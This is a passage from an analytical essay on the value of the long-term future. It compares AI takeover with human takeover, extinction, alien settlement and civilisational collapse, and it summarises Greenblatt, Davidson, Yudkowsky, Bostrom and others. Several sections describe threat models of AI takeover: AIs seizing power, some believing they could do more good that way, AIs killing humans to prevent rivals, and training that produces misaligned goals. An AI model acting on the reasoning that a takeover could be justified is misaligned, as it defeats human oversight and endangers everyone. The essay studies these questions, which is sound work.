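Barnett argues that, among AIs people might actually build, a totalist has only weak reasons to prefer aligned ones, because aligned AI would carry out human wishes and few humans are totalists. People mostly create other conscious beings for some further purpose, such as food, and most would rather preserve wild nature than replace it with data centres full of happy minds. He expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. Whether their machines were conscious would then depend mainly on what was efficient to produce, and similar pressures would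 apply if AIs were in charge.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed about where the value would come from. On a totalist view, he expects nearly all of it to come from people who deliberately try to create good lives, because this could produce far more value per unit of computing power than economic activity does as a side effect. Altruists wouldn't have to be a majority. If 90% of the wealth belonged to people competing for status, they might bid for land on Earth or the most beautiful stars and leave vast amounts of cheap computing power to altruists with the other 10%. Greenblatt also thinks that careful reflection would bring some humans closer to his own moral views than it would bring AIs.

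The value of a future run by misaligned AI depends heavily on whether any powerful AIs would want roughly what an altruistic human wants, as a made-up calculation shows. Suppose ordinary economic activity produces 1 unit of value for each unit of resources, and deliberate altruism produces 100. If people devote 10% of their resources to altruism, their future is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9. An AI civilisation with no such altruism is worth 1, or about 9% as much. If AIs devote 5% of their resources to the same kind of altruism, their future is worth 5.95, or about 55% as much as the human one.

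Barnett replied that an AI making itself blissfully happy for selfish reasons produces as much happiness as an altruist who makes someone else equally happy. Greenblatt accepted that selfish pleasure counts but expected it to involve far fewer beings, since a selfish agent has no reason to fill the universe with others. Christiano had similarly doubted that much value would arise by accident. He wrote that if an AI happens to want things that turn out to be conscious, they probably won't have good experiences on a morally significant scale, because nobody will be optimising for that. Greenblatt acknowledged that his considerations didn't make a clear case against misaligned AI. They do make it harder to treat the two kinds of future as equal merely because most humans aren't totalists.

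Barnett's later post, *The standard case for delaying AI*, contrasts an asteroid that destroys all complex life with an AI takeover, which may leave a civilisation of AIs spreading between the stars. He suspects that people who treat these outcomes as equally bad are relying on an unstated preference for the human species. He recommends suspending judgement about whether the AIs' civilisation would be better or worse than a human one until there is evidence about the goals advanced AIs would have.

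His critics answered that the evidence favors humans, because each generation shares genes and culture with the next, which makes the next more likely to care about similar things. Others pointed out that at least some humans are known to want what a totalist wants, while nobody knows whether any future AIs will. These are reasons to expect less value from AI than from humans, but they don't justify an estimate of zero. Someone who gave even a 10% chance to AIs being as valuable as humans, and assigned zero value to every other AI future, would put V at a tenth of the value of success.

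Another reason to prefer aligned AI doesn't depend on V being low. If people keep control, they can study the question and hand over the future to AI later, but a takeover would probably be permanent. Christiano therefore recommends building aligned AI even if a misaligned one would probably be good. Barnett objects that keeping the option open is valuable only if humans would choose well, and he sees no neutral reason to assume they would.

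### The values of an AI that takes over

The AIs that matter here are the ones that would seize power. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compares them with people who would use AI to do the same. He leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad, although he presents the piece as a rough research note.

Davidson found the AI models of early 2025 more patient, honest and selfless than people usually are. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, while developers reward models for good behaviour and can monitor them much more closely. But a takeover would be evidence that something had gone wrong, so an AI that seizes power probably has worse values than the average AI. Since nobody knows much about the values of future AIs, the worst of them could be very strange. People who seize power are also worse than average, and Davidson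 thinks they are more likely than AIs to be vengeful or sadistic.

Davidson still regards a takeover as only moderate evidence that an AI has bad aims. It would mainly show that developers had failed to make the AI accept human control, and they might do so and still give it decent values. For instance, an AI could care about human welfare and seize power because it thought it could do more good that way. He also doubts that AIs would care about wholly alien things, because humans and AIs seem to understand the world through many of the same general concepts.

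Commenters on the LessWrong version of Davidson's post disputed that last point. Trained systems often learn a different goal from the one their trainers intended, such as recognising rulers instead of tumours. One commenter expected the unintended goals of more complex systems to be increasingly hard to express in human terms, but admitted to having no strong evidence for this. Another pointed out that learning the wrong goal is different from learning an alien one, since rulers are a human concept. The same person thought interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a model, provided better evidence against Davidson. When researchers replace part of a model with a module that follows their plain-language description of that part, the replacement often works badly.

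The training methods may matter more than this dispute. Davidson warned that future models would spend much of their training on tasks such as writing software, with automatic rewards for success. This could give them a strong desire to solve difficult problems, or an aversion to falling behind schedule, without any concern for people. An AI with only such drives might do something almost worthless with the future. Davidson expected developers to keep some training in helpfulness and honesty, so he thought AIs might waste large parts of the future but still create a great deal of value. A commenter writing as evhub was more pessimistic and argued that heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, would make takeover more likely and worsen the values of the AIs that took over.

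Ranking AI takeover above human takeover doesn't show that either is worth much. But the ranking conflicts with valuing a human dictatorship well above zero and an AI takeover at zero, so anyone who holds that view needs a reason for the difference. One possible reason, which Davidson's critics gave for expecting extinction more often under AI, is that a dictator would want other people around, if only to be loved or feared by them. Others replied that a dictator with advanced technology might prefer the company of AIs.

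### Whether people would survive

Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) predicts that a large fraction of people would die in a takeover but that extinction is unlikely. The main reason for hope is that a powerful AI might need only a tiny share of its resources to spare people, so even a slight concern for humans learned in training could lead it to do so.

Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculates that if AIs surrounded the Sun with a shell of solar collectors, they would lose less than a billionth of their energy by leaving a gap for Earth. He compares asking them to do so to asking Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion at the time, for $77.18. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't mean he would send the money. Similarly, AIs would leave the gap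 only if they had some reason to.

Slight concern for people might not be enough for an AI to spare Earth. An AI that chose once between Earth and a little more energy might choose Earth, but one carrying out a long plan would face the choice many times. If it had a 90% chance of sparing Earth at each of fifty independent decisions, the chance that Earth survived them all would be about 0.5%. And if weak preferences do guide what an AI does with Earth, some could be bad for people, such as a preference for restoring the ecosystem or filling the planet with more intelligent inhabitants.

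An AI might also have a reason to kill humans, because people who had built one superintelligence could build a rival. Over a long enough period, killing everyone could be simpler than watching them all. But killing the last people in remote places might achieve very little, because they would have no means of building a rival.

In his *Shortform* notes (2026), John Clark Levin agrees with some of Greenblatt's approach but expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. He thinks humans would fight back, so they are unlikely to die as passive victims of rapid industrial growth. Some misaligned AIs might also seriously harm their own interests, for example by killing everyone after a scientific discovery upset their understanding of the world. Overall, he estimates a 29% chance that humans go extinct or only a tiny remnant survives in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that AI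 kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills less than 1%. If a takeover happens, he expects about 89% of people to die.

These estimates rest on very little evidence, and survival would not necessarily be pleasant. An AI that wanted only to preserve the human species might keep people unconscious in self-sustaining containers. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that survival is possible but compares it to drinking poison and being saved by a miracle cure that leaves you paralysed from the neck down. The comparison illustrates why a chance of survival might not make the gamble attractive, but it isn't evidence of what life under AI rule would be like.

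On a person-affecting view, the survivors could account for most of the value at stake. With a 20% chance of takeover, a person's chance of dying in one is 5% if takeovers kill a quarter of people on average, and 18% if they kill nine-tenths. Some takeovers might be better for the survivors than never having advanced AI, if AI medicine gave them long and healthy lives, though survival might be worse than death if they lived as captives.

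On an impersonal view that adds up welfare, the same survivors add little to the total. A humanity confined to Earth and its sunlight would have less than a billionth of the Sun's energy and nothing from any other star, so the value of the future would depend on what the AIs did with everything else. Greenblatt accordingly says that, on typical worldviews, whether takeover would kill 25% of people or 90% shouldn't much change what anyone does. But on a view that sets a low limit on how good the future can be, leaving people Earth might preserve most of the value at stake, provided the AIs caused no great suffering elsewhere.

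### Futures worse than extinction

A takeover could also leave a future with negative value. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and an AI that needed vast numbers of workers, whether robots or software, might build them to feel pain if this was the most efficient way to make them do their jobs. It could do this without being cruel if it was indifferent to their suffering. Humans evolved empathy partly because they depended on one another, but an AI with no rivals might have no use for it.

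It isn't clear how much suffering such work would need. A worker intelligent enough to foresee the consequences of its actions might not need anything as crude as pain, but fear and stress could still be useful. The amount of suffering also depends on which systems can suffer. If simple programs can, an indifferent AI might create enormous numbers of them without noticing, but it might create very few sufferers if suffering requires something rarer, such as a particular kind of self-awareness.

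Conflict is another possible cause, since one AI could threaten to torture beings that another cared about, and sometimes carry out the threat. Davidson expects AIs capable of taking over to handle threats better than humans would, although he notes that a human ruler could follow AI advice. An AI with values close to human ones might be more dangerous in this respect than a paperclip maker. It would have more reason to keep minds like ours in existence, and a small error in what it wanted for them could leave them in terrible conditions.

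Even a small chance of such a future can pull the average below zero. Suppose that after a takeover there is a probability q of a future worth −B, and that otherwise the future is worth v. The average is

V = (1 − q) × v − q × B

and it is negative whenever q is greater than v / (v + B). If v is 0.1 and B is 10, this happens at a probability of about 1%. If badness has no floor, B could be much larger than 10 and the threshold lower still.

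Human control wouldn't rule out futures with vast suffering. People might spread wild animals that suffer across many planets, create digital minds and mistreat them, or put a sadist in charge. If vast suffering lowered the expected value of human and AI futures by the same amount, the benefit of preventing a takeover would be unchanged, since it depends on the difference between them. A negative V therefore strengthens the case for preventing takeover only if AI rule is more likely than human control to lead to vast suffering, or would lead to more of it.

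### An illustrative average

The table gives invented probabilities for what follows a takeover and values each outcome on a scale where extinction is 0 and AI success is 1. The values reflect an impersonal view and exclude the deaths during the takeover itself.

| Future after takeover | Probability | Value | Contribution to V |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs without experiences make paperclips | 50% | 0 | 0 |
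| Sentient AIs pursue alien aims | 30% | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| AIs keep much of what human data taught them | 18% | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| The future contains vast suffering | 2% | −2 | −0.04 |
| **Average** | | | **0.08** |

With these figures, V is 0.08 even though the most likely future is worth zero. In the opening example, where failure had a 20% probability, building advanced AI would be worth 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.816, up from 0.8 when failure counted as zero. Doubling the value assigned to the AIs with alien aims would raise V to 0.11 and the value of building to 0.822.

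The result is much more sensitive to how bad the suffering would be. If the probability stays at 2% but that future is worth −10 instead of −2, V falls to −0.08 and the value of building falls to 0.784. If that future is worth −100, V falls to −1.88 and the value of building falls to 0.424.

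## What might follow humanity: later species and alien civilisations

*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* points out that the universe may not stay empty after human extinction. Another species on Earth could develop a civilisation, or aliens could settle this region of space. If nobody else would ever use the resources humanity leaves behind, a pandemic that kills everyone would be as bad for the distant future as an AI that covers the galaxy in paperclips.

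In Forethought's *Supplement*, MacAskill and Trammell guess that if only *Homo sapiens* died out, other life on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before the planet becomes uninhabitable. If no intelligent life from Earth settled our corner of the cosmos, they think there is about an even chance that aliens would. They say both likelihoods are hard to know, and they give no calculation for either.

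A later species would raise S, the chance of surviving this century in the S × F model, because S includes the survival of any intelligent life from Earth. Tonn (2007), in *Futures Sustainability*, points out that a successor would have to evolve and then avoid extinction itself, so the two probabilities multiply. If they were 60% and 80%, the chance of a lasting successor would be 48%. If humans would otherwise have an 80% chance of lasting, a pandemic that killed them all would lower Earth's chance of a lasting civilisation from 80% to 48%, instead of to zero. On a person-affecting view, a successor would not make human extinction any less bad.

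### How aliens change the value of survival

Aliens affect F because MacAskill and Trammell count only the difference that life from Earth makes to the universe. Let f be the expected value of the future and f* be the value of the best feasible future, both calculated as if there were no aliens. Let A be the fraction of humanity's potential resources that aliens would use if life from Earth did not. Forethought's correction for aliens assumes that humans and aliens would evenly split the resources both could have used, that both would on average use them equally well, and that value is proportional to resources.

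Humanity then takes A/2 of the resources from the aliens, who would have produced fA/2 with them. Subtracting this loss from both the expected future and the best one gives

F = (f − fA/2) / (f* − fA/2)

If f = 0.1, f* = 1 and A = 0.5, the aliens lose 0.1 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.025. F is then 0.075 / 0.975, or about 0.077, compared with 0.1 without aliens. F falls because subtracting 0.025 removes a quarter of the expected value but only a fortieth of the best feasible value.

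This formula leaves out the resources that humanity loses to the aliens. With an even split, humanity has only 1 − A/2 of what it would have had alone. Including this loss gives

F = (f − fA) / (f* − f*A/2 − fA/2)

which is 0.05 / 0.725, or about 0.069. The omission matters more as A rises. At A = 1, aliens would use everything equally well without us, so humanity's survival should add nothing in expectation. The fuller formula gives 0, but the published one still gives about 0.053. Either way, aliens lower F.

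The assumption that aliens would use resources as well as humans is the hardest to support. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* notes that researchers have made progress on how common such civilisations are, but have hardly begun to compare how much value they would produce. Suppose aliens would produce value g from the same resources that humans would use to produce f. Humanity's survival then adds f − A(f + g)/2. With the same f and A as before, this is 0.075 if aliens produce nothing of value, 0.05 if they produce as much as humans, and zero if they produce three times as much. Assuming that g equals f is a reasonable default for someone who knows nothing about aliens, but someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that value depends on details of human evolution should expect g to be much lower than f.

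Tabarrok (2022), in *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, goes further, arguing that if there are many morally valuable aliens, humanity's future is a vanishingly small part of what matters and longtermism no longer helps us decide what to do. This doesn't follow from the number of aliens alone. Flourishing aliens in places humans could never reach add the same value to every outcome, so they don't change how much better one outcome is than another. On an impersonal view that adds up welfare, humanity's survival matters less only to the extent that aliens would use the same resources if humanity died out.

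### Why an expanding AI could be worse than extinction

If humanity goes extinct, the resources it could have used are left for later species or alien civilisations, unless an AI expands through space and takes them. The table counts everything that humans, AIs and aliens would make with those resources, again with f = 0.1 and A = 0.5. It assumes that no later species evolves on Earth and that an AI would split resources with aliens in the same way humans would.

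| Future | Total value | Value with extinction at 0 | Value with worthless AI at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives and expands | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| Humanity goes extinct | 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 |
| A worthless AI expands | 0.025 | −0.025 | 0 |

If extinction is set at 0, the worthless AI scores −0.025. That is too far below zero to count as a near-zero future, so preventing it would count as work on flourishing. MacAskill and Trammell don't want to strengthen their case for work on flourishing by relabelling the prevention of AI takeover as such work. They therefore set the zero point at a takeover by AIs that spread, have no experiences and pursue a valueless goal such as making paperclips. Shifting the scale doesn't change any decision.

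They add that aliens still lower F on the new scale, but this doesn't seem to follow from their assumptions. Humanity's expected future is now worth 0.075 and its best feasible future 0.75. Aliens reduce both by the same proportion, so F returns to 0.1.

On any of these scales, preventing the worthless takeover adds 0.075 and preventing extinction adds 0.05. A takeover would be no worse than extinction only if the misaligned AI used its resources at least about a third as well as humans would. Someone who expects many aliens should therefore prefer takeover to extinction only if they think the AI's values are more than slightly good.

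Later species widen this gap, because an AI that kept control of Earth could stop them from developing a civilisation, while one that killed everyone and then broke down would not. A permanent collapse falls somewhere in between. Its survivors would leave other star systems to aliens, but they might stop another species on Earth from taking humanity's place, even if they never rebuilt industry.

### Whether intelligence would evolve again on Earth

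Much of the evidence on how easily intelligence evolves comes from an argument by the physicist Brandon Carter. In 1983, he noted that the time humans took to appear on Earth was similar to the Sun's expected lifetime. He saw no reason why these two timescales should typically match. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should have appeared earlier. Carter concluded that it usually evolves far more slowly, so most planets become uninhabitable first and observers exist only on the exceptions where it evolved in time.

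In his model, intelligence requires several "hard steps", each of which would typically take longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n steps by time t is proportional to tⁿ, so when they all happen, the last one usually comes late in the habitable period. Current estimates are that complex life on Earth has only another 0.8 to 1.3 billion years left.

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, turned this into a statistical estimate. For the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence, they began by giving equal weight to every order of magnitude of waiting time from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁰ billion years. They then updated on the dates in the fossil record, correcting for the fact that only planets where intelligence evolved have observers. In a version of the analysis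 that left out sexual reproduction, this update reduced the weight on combinations of waiting times that gave Earth a better than 1% chance of producing intelligence from 27% to about 0.2%.

The fossil record can't distinguish a very long waiting time from an even longer one, so the result depends on the upper limit assumed for waiting times. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that only an implausibly low limit would reverse it. With three transitions, a limit of about 40 billion years would still leave only 10% of the weight on rates that gave Earth better than a 10% chance.

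This is much stronger evidence about aliens than about a later species on Earth. Aliens have to start from a lifeless planet and complete every step, whereas human extinction would leave complex cells and animals in place, so only the step to a technological species would have to happen again. If that step occurs at a constant rate, with an average wait of β years, the chance that it happens within T years is 1 − e^(−T/β). With a billion years left, the chance is 63% if β is one billion, 10% if it is ten billion and 1% if it is a hundred billion. MacAskill and Trammell's estimate of "more likely than not" requires β to be below about 1.4 billion years.

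*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) proposes that there may have been no hard steps at all. An innovation found only once among living species may have evolved several times, with the other lineages leaving no trace. For example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures 90 to 140 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants and long after them. If it had done so a billion years earlier and then died out, nobody would know. The first species to develop an innovation may also fill the available niche and so prevent others from repeating it.

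Environmental changes could explain the long delays. Mills and colleagues estimate that people need at least 53% to 59% of today's atmospheric oxygen to live somewhere permanently, and that open fires need about 88%. Oxygen has reliably been that high for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of Earth's history. On this account, humans appeared fairly soon after Earth could support them. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model.

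The paper also questions how unusual human intelligence is. Crows and octopuses use tools, and many animals have some of the abilities that technology depends on. Humans may have blocked others from following them by driving out close relatives such as the Neanderthals. If so, human extinction would give other species a chance to develop similar intelligence. In Popular Science's *New theory ups the odds that intelligent aliens exist*, Mills says he would find it comforting if Earth got another chance.

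But competition from humans can't explain why no technological species appeared before them. In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, Watson (2025) treats their absence as a reason to count the human step as unlikely, since he sees no fundamental obstacle to such a species at any time in the last 500 million years. He accepts that slow environmental change accounts for part of the delay, and reduces the number of hard steps to two or three, including the human one. Mills and colleagues note that an ancient industrial civilisation might have left traces too faint or ambiguous to recognise, but that possibility isn't evidence that one existed.

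We would expect a wait of 400 million years if β were 0.4 billion years, which would make a successor about 92% likely within the next billion years. The same wait is also compatible with a much longer β, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet where the step had happened. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed for the late arrival of oxygen, faster rates became more probable, but over 60% of the probability remained on rates that gave intelligence less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving. Assuming a constant rate may understate the chance of a successor, since evolution would start from today's crows and apes rather than from the first land vertebrates. "More likely than not" is a reasonable guess if Mills and colleagues are right, but probably too high if Watson is.

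### Whether aliens would settle this region

In the same version of their model, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put about 70% of the weight on rates that give an Earth-like planet less than a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of producing intelligence. They estimate that the observable universe has about 10²⁴ stars, so we could easily be alone in it, in which case A would be close to zero. Finding a second, independent origin of life would weaken this conclusion, as would accepting the self-indication assumption, a disputed principle that favours theories on which more observers exist.

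The hard-steps model can also support the opposite conclusion about A. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) start from the fact that many stars will far outlive the Sun. If those stars' planets can host advanced life, hard steps imply that most of it should appear in the distant future, which makes humans surprisingly early. They explain this by proposing that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, leaving no empty regions where latecomers could evolve.

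Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from Earth's history, with six as the middle estimate, and assume that the present is a typical time for an expanding civilisation to begin. They infer that such civilisations expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, because otherwise we would probably see some of them. From these three inputs, they estimate that expanding civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Aliens can therefore be extremely rare and still reach us. If humanity never expanded, alien civilisations would eventually take almost everything it could have used, so A would be close to 1.

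These figures depend on assumptions that other researchers dispute. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that planets around small, long-lived stars are hostile to complex life, which would explain why we arrived so early. If there were no hard steps, as Mills and colleagues suggest, our early arrival would be much less puzzling. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that expansion by machines could be hard to see, in which case an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence of how fast aliens spread or whether they are already on their way.

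MacAskill and Trammell's even chance lies between these extremes, but the evidence doesn't favour it over other values in that range. In the earlier example, if A is 0, preventing extinction and preventing a worthless AI takeover each add 0.1. If A is 1 and aliens use resources as well as humans would, preventing extinction adds nothing to the long-run total, while preventing the takeover still adds 0.05.

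## The argument that civilisation will collapse without advanced AI

The bleak passage that Millwood had in mind is in Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), a review of an online debate about pausing AI development. Alexander puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. He thinks that if people never build AI, there is a better than 50% chance that we end up "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within the next 100 years.

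He thinks people would most likely kill themselves with synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. If they didn't, he thinks stagnation, spreading authoritarianism, mob rule, falling birth rates and what he regards as genetic decline would make the world poorer and its institutions worse. He doesn't worry much about any of this, because he thinks these problems would take a few generations to become critical and he expects some powerful technology to transform the situation first. They would be decisive only if the world banned every such technology.

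Alexander writes that short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much more likely to go well without adding much to the risk of social collapse, and he is willing to consider trying one. He does not treat the fact that 20% is less than 50% as a reason for AI companies to hurry. His position is consistent with his percentages, because a 50% risk spread evenly over a century is only about 0.7% a year.

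### The four premises

Some people might go further than Alexander and conclude that a future without advanced AI is worth so little that even a large transition risk is acceptable. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Without greater-than-human intelligence, human extinction or civilisational collapse is likely.
2. The collapse would be permanent.
3. AI is the only available route to greater intelligence.
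4. Aligned advanced AI would end the danger.

Alexander mainly argues that extinction or collapse is likely. He names causes and links to other writing about the slower ones. He discusses other routes to greater intelligence only briefly, saying that genetic enhancement is the only other technology he knows of that could change the situation as much, and that he thinks it would be even easier to ban. He assumes the remaining two premises. He does not explain why the survivors of a collapse could not rebuild, or how AI would remove the dangers he lists.

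The lack of an argument that the decline would be permanent matters because "dead" and "careening towards Venezuela" are very different outcomes. Venezuela's economy collapsed in the 2010s, but the country still has more than 20 million people and could recover. If 40 of Alexander's 50 percentage points represent declines that later generations reverse, the chance of a permanent loss is 10%, half his figure for AI. A civilisation that recovered could also build advanced AI later, so giving it up now would not lose its benefits for good.

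### Engineered pandemics and nuclear war

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from each of several causes over the next century. He gave engineered pandemics 1 in 30, nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each, and natural pandemics 1 in 10,000. He put misaligned AI at 1 in 10 and the total at 1 in 6, so everything other than AI accounted for only about seven percentage points. Much of that came from unforeseen human-made risks, which he put at about 3%, the same as engineered pandemics (Bernard 2023, *Charting the precipice*).

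*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that these figures show only the right order of magnitude. In *The Precipice Revisited*, about four years after the book came out, he reassessed four of the largest risks. He judged that the danger from climate change had fallen and the danger from nuclear weapons had risen, with greater international tension and a possible new arms race. The picture for pandemics was mixed, because COVID-19 had exposed serious weaknesses but had also led to better vaccines and protective technology.

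Ord's numbers combine extinction with collapses from which humanity never recovers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament, which it reported in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The participants included experts on each danger and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They gave separate estimates of the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years and the chance of extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

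Alexander has since given more detailed figures in *My AI Opinions* (2026). He puts the chance that humanity destroys itself during a hypothetical 30-year pause in AI development at 5% from biological weapons, 5% from nuclear weapons and 5% from social decline. He calls these "fake numbers", meaning that he made them up to show how seriously he takes the problem.

| Forecast | Period | Outcome | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear war |
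|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | A century from 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Until 2100 | More than 10% of people die | 0.8% | 4% |
| Tournament experts | Until 2100 | More than 10% of people die | 3% | 8% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Until 2100 | Extinction | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| Tournament experts | Until 2100 | Extinction | 1% | 0.55% |
| Alexander | A 30-year pause | Humanity destroys itself | 5% | 5% |

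The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was more than 50 times as likely as extinction by nuclear war, while the experts thought it was about 15 times as likely. This makes sense because a war could kill billions of people through blast and famine and still leave survivors in countries far from the fighting. The two groups disagreed most about extinction by an engineered pathogen, which the experts thought was 100 times as likely as the superforecasters did. The disagreement is hard to resolve because nobody can check such forecasts against a record of past extinctions.

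The tournament figures in the table are forecasts of catastrophe and extinction, not of collapse. The Black Death may have killed a tenth of the world's people, which would roughly meet the tournament's standard for a catastrophe, but Europe's states and cities recovered. The chance that pandemics or nuclear war will cause a worldwide loss of industry probably lies between the catastrophe and extinction figures. Even if every catastrophe led to a collapse, the risk would be far below 50%, because the median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, including AI, was 20% among experts and 9% among superforecasters.

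Alexander's 5% for nuclear war is therefore surprisingly high. It is 50 times Ord's estimate, though it covers less than a third as many years. It exceeds even the experts' estimate for a nuclear catastrophe, which is about 3% over 30 years if the risk is constant. He may be counting wars that would leave most people alive, or he may be more pessimistic than the forecasters.

His three figures combine to about a 14% risk over 30 years. If the yearly risk stayed the same, the total would reach 40% over a century, below the "50%+" figure from 2023. But he had expected social problems to take generations to become critical, so the later decades could be worse than the first three.

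Alexander says the risk from a 30-year pause is almost as high as his 20% for AI, but this comparison leaves out some of the AI risks he recognises. His 20% is the chance that the first AIs able to overpower humanity would want to eliminate it. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance that humanity permanently loses much of its potential because the AIs are partly misaligned, an abhorrent regime controls them, or there is a war or bioweapon attack on the way to superintelligence. The combined risk is 44% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44). Since he counts social decline as a risk of the pause, he should also count permanent dictatorship as a risk of AI. But some of the extra risk would exist without AI, so 44% overstates what AI itself adds.

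He still favours pausing. At the same yearly rate, a five-year pause would add about 2.5% to the risk of destruction from other causes. He thinks the difference between an excellent, well-funded alignment effort and a rushed, mediocre one is worth about 20 percentage points of AI risk. A pause that achieved even a quarter of that improvement would be worthwhile, which is why he calls shorter pauses "no-brainers".

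The estimates from Ord and the tournament's participants also allow for advanced AI arriving partway through the century and increasing or reducing the other dangers, so they are not forecasts for a world without it. Someone who expects AI to provide strong defences soon would give lower figures than they would for a century without it. The forecasts are only a rough guide to background risk, but they offer little support for the claim that pandemics and nuclear war alone make destruction likely within 100 years.

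### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Today's forecasts could still be a poor guide to later centuries if technology keeps making destruction easier. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or shades of grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, but it cannot undo an invention, and Bostrom sees little sign that it has chosen carefully what to invent.

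According to the hypothesis, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and the world has no reliable way to solve serious global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so widely that some would act destructively even if they suffered greatly for it.

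His best-known example is an alternative history in which anyone can make a nuclear weapon from simple materials. The risk would be high even though most people would never use one. Suppose a million people could each destroy a city, and each has a one in ten million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does it is about 9.5% a year, or 63% over a decade. If only a thousand people could, it would be 0.1% over a decade. A technology can therefore become far more dangerous without becoming more powerful, because more people can use it. This is why many people worry more about biology than about nuclear weapons, which still require rare materials and large facilities.

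Black balls could take other forms. A technology might lead powerful states to believe that whoever struck first would win, giving even leaders who wanted peace a reason to attack. Another might give millions of people a reason to do a little damage each, as fossil fuels do, but with much worse total effects. Or scientists might cause a disaster through an experiment whose danger they had not understood.

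The hypothesis supports the premise that collapse is likely, but not the premise that it would be permanent. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from many such events, although a recovered civilisation would again risk inventing a technology that devastates it. Bostrom says it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim to have shown that it is true.

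The hypothesis also fits awkwardly with the slower half of Alexander's argument, because it applies only if technology keeps advancing, whereas his alternative to a biological disaster includes technological stagnation. A stagnating world would develop new technologies more slowly, so the two dangers partly offset each other. The offset is only partial because existing technology might already be dangerous enough to cause a collapse, or might become so as it gets cheaper. But someone who estimates the risk from rapidly advancing biology and the risk from stagnation separately cannot simply add them.

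Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world, none of which depends on superintelligence: slowing the most dangerous technologies, reducing the number of people who want to do harm, policing that can stop dangerous acts before they happen, and global governance strong enough to restrain states. Such policing might require surveillance of everyone, which Bostrom acknowledges could help a tyrant take permanent control. This is a serious danger, but if a government could run such a system without superintelligence, the vulnerable world hypothesis alone doesn't show that advanced AI is necessary for survival.

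### Whether aligned AI would end the danger

The hope that AI would make humanity safe is a form of the "time of perils" view, which Bernard, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, traces to Carl Sagan and Derek Parfit. On this view, existential risk is unusually high now but will fall very low if humanity gets through the present period. Bernard quotes Alexander's passage as one example and divides the version that relies on AI into 18 premises. Several of them concern what aligned AI would have to do after it was built.

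An aligned AI would have to be capable enough to deal with the other dangers and to stop anyone from deploying a misaligned AI later. It would also have to stay aligned indefinitely and out of the hands of people who would misuse it. Finally, there could be no fatal danger that both people and their AI had failed to foresee. If each of these five conditions independently had an 80% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be 33%.

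That figure is probably too low. Bernard notes that the premises are correlated, because an AI able to solve other existential risks would also be more likely to be able to stop a misaligned rival. He also warns that splitting a claim into many steps can make it look less likely than it is. He was arguing against the strong claim that work on existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable, which holds only if the danger stays very low for a very long time. AI could be worth some risk even if it achieved much less than that.

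Suppose the background risk of destruction is 50% a century. If AI removed half of the yearly risk, the chance of destruction within a century would fall to 29%, and if it removed nine-tenths, to about 7%. The larger reduction might seem close to safety to someone alive today, but the chance of destruction would still reach 50% within a thousand years. A civilisation that could last for millions of years would need AI to keep lowering the risk, or to make destruction impossible, perhaps by spreading people across many star systems.

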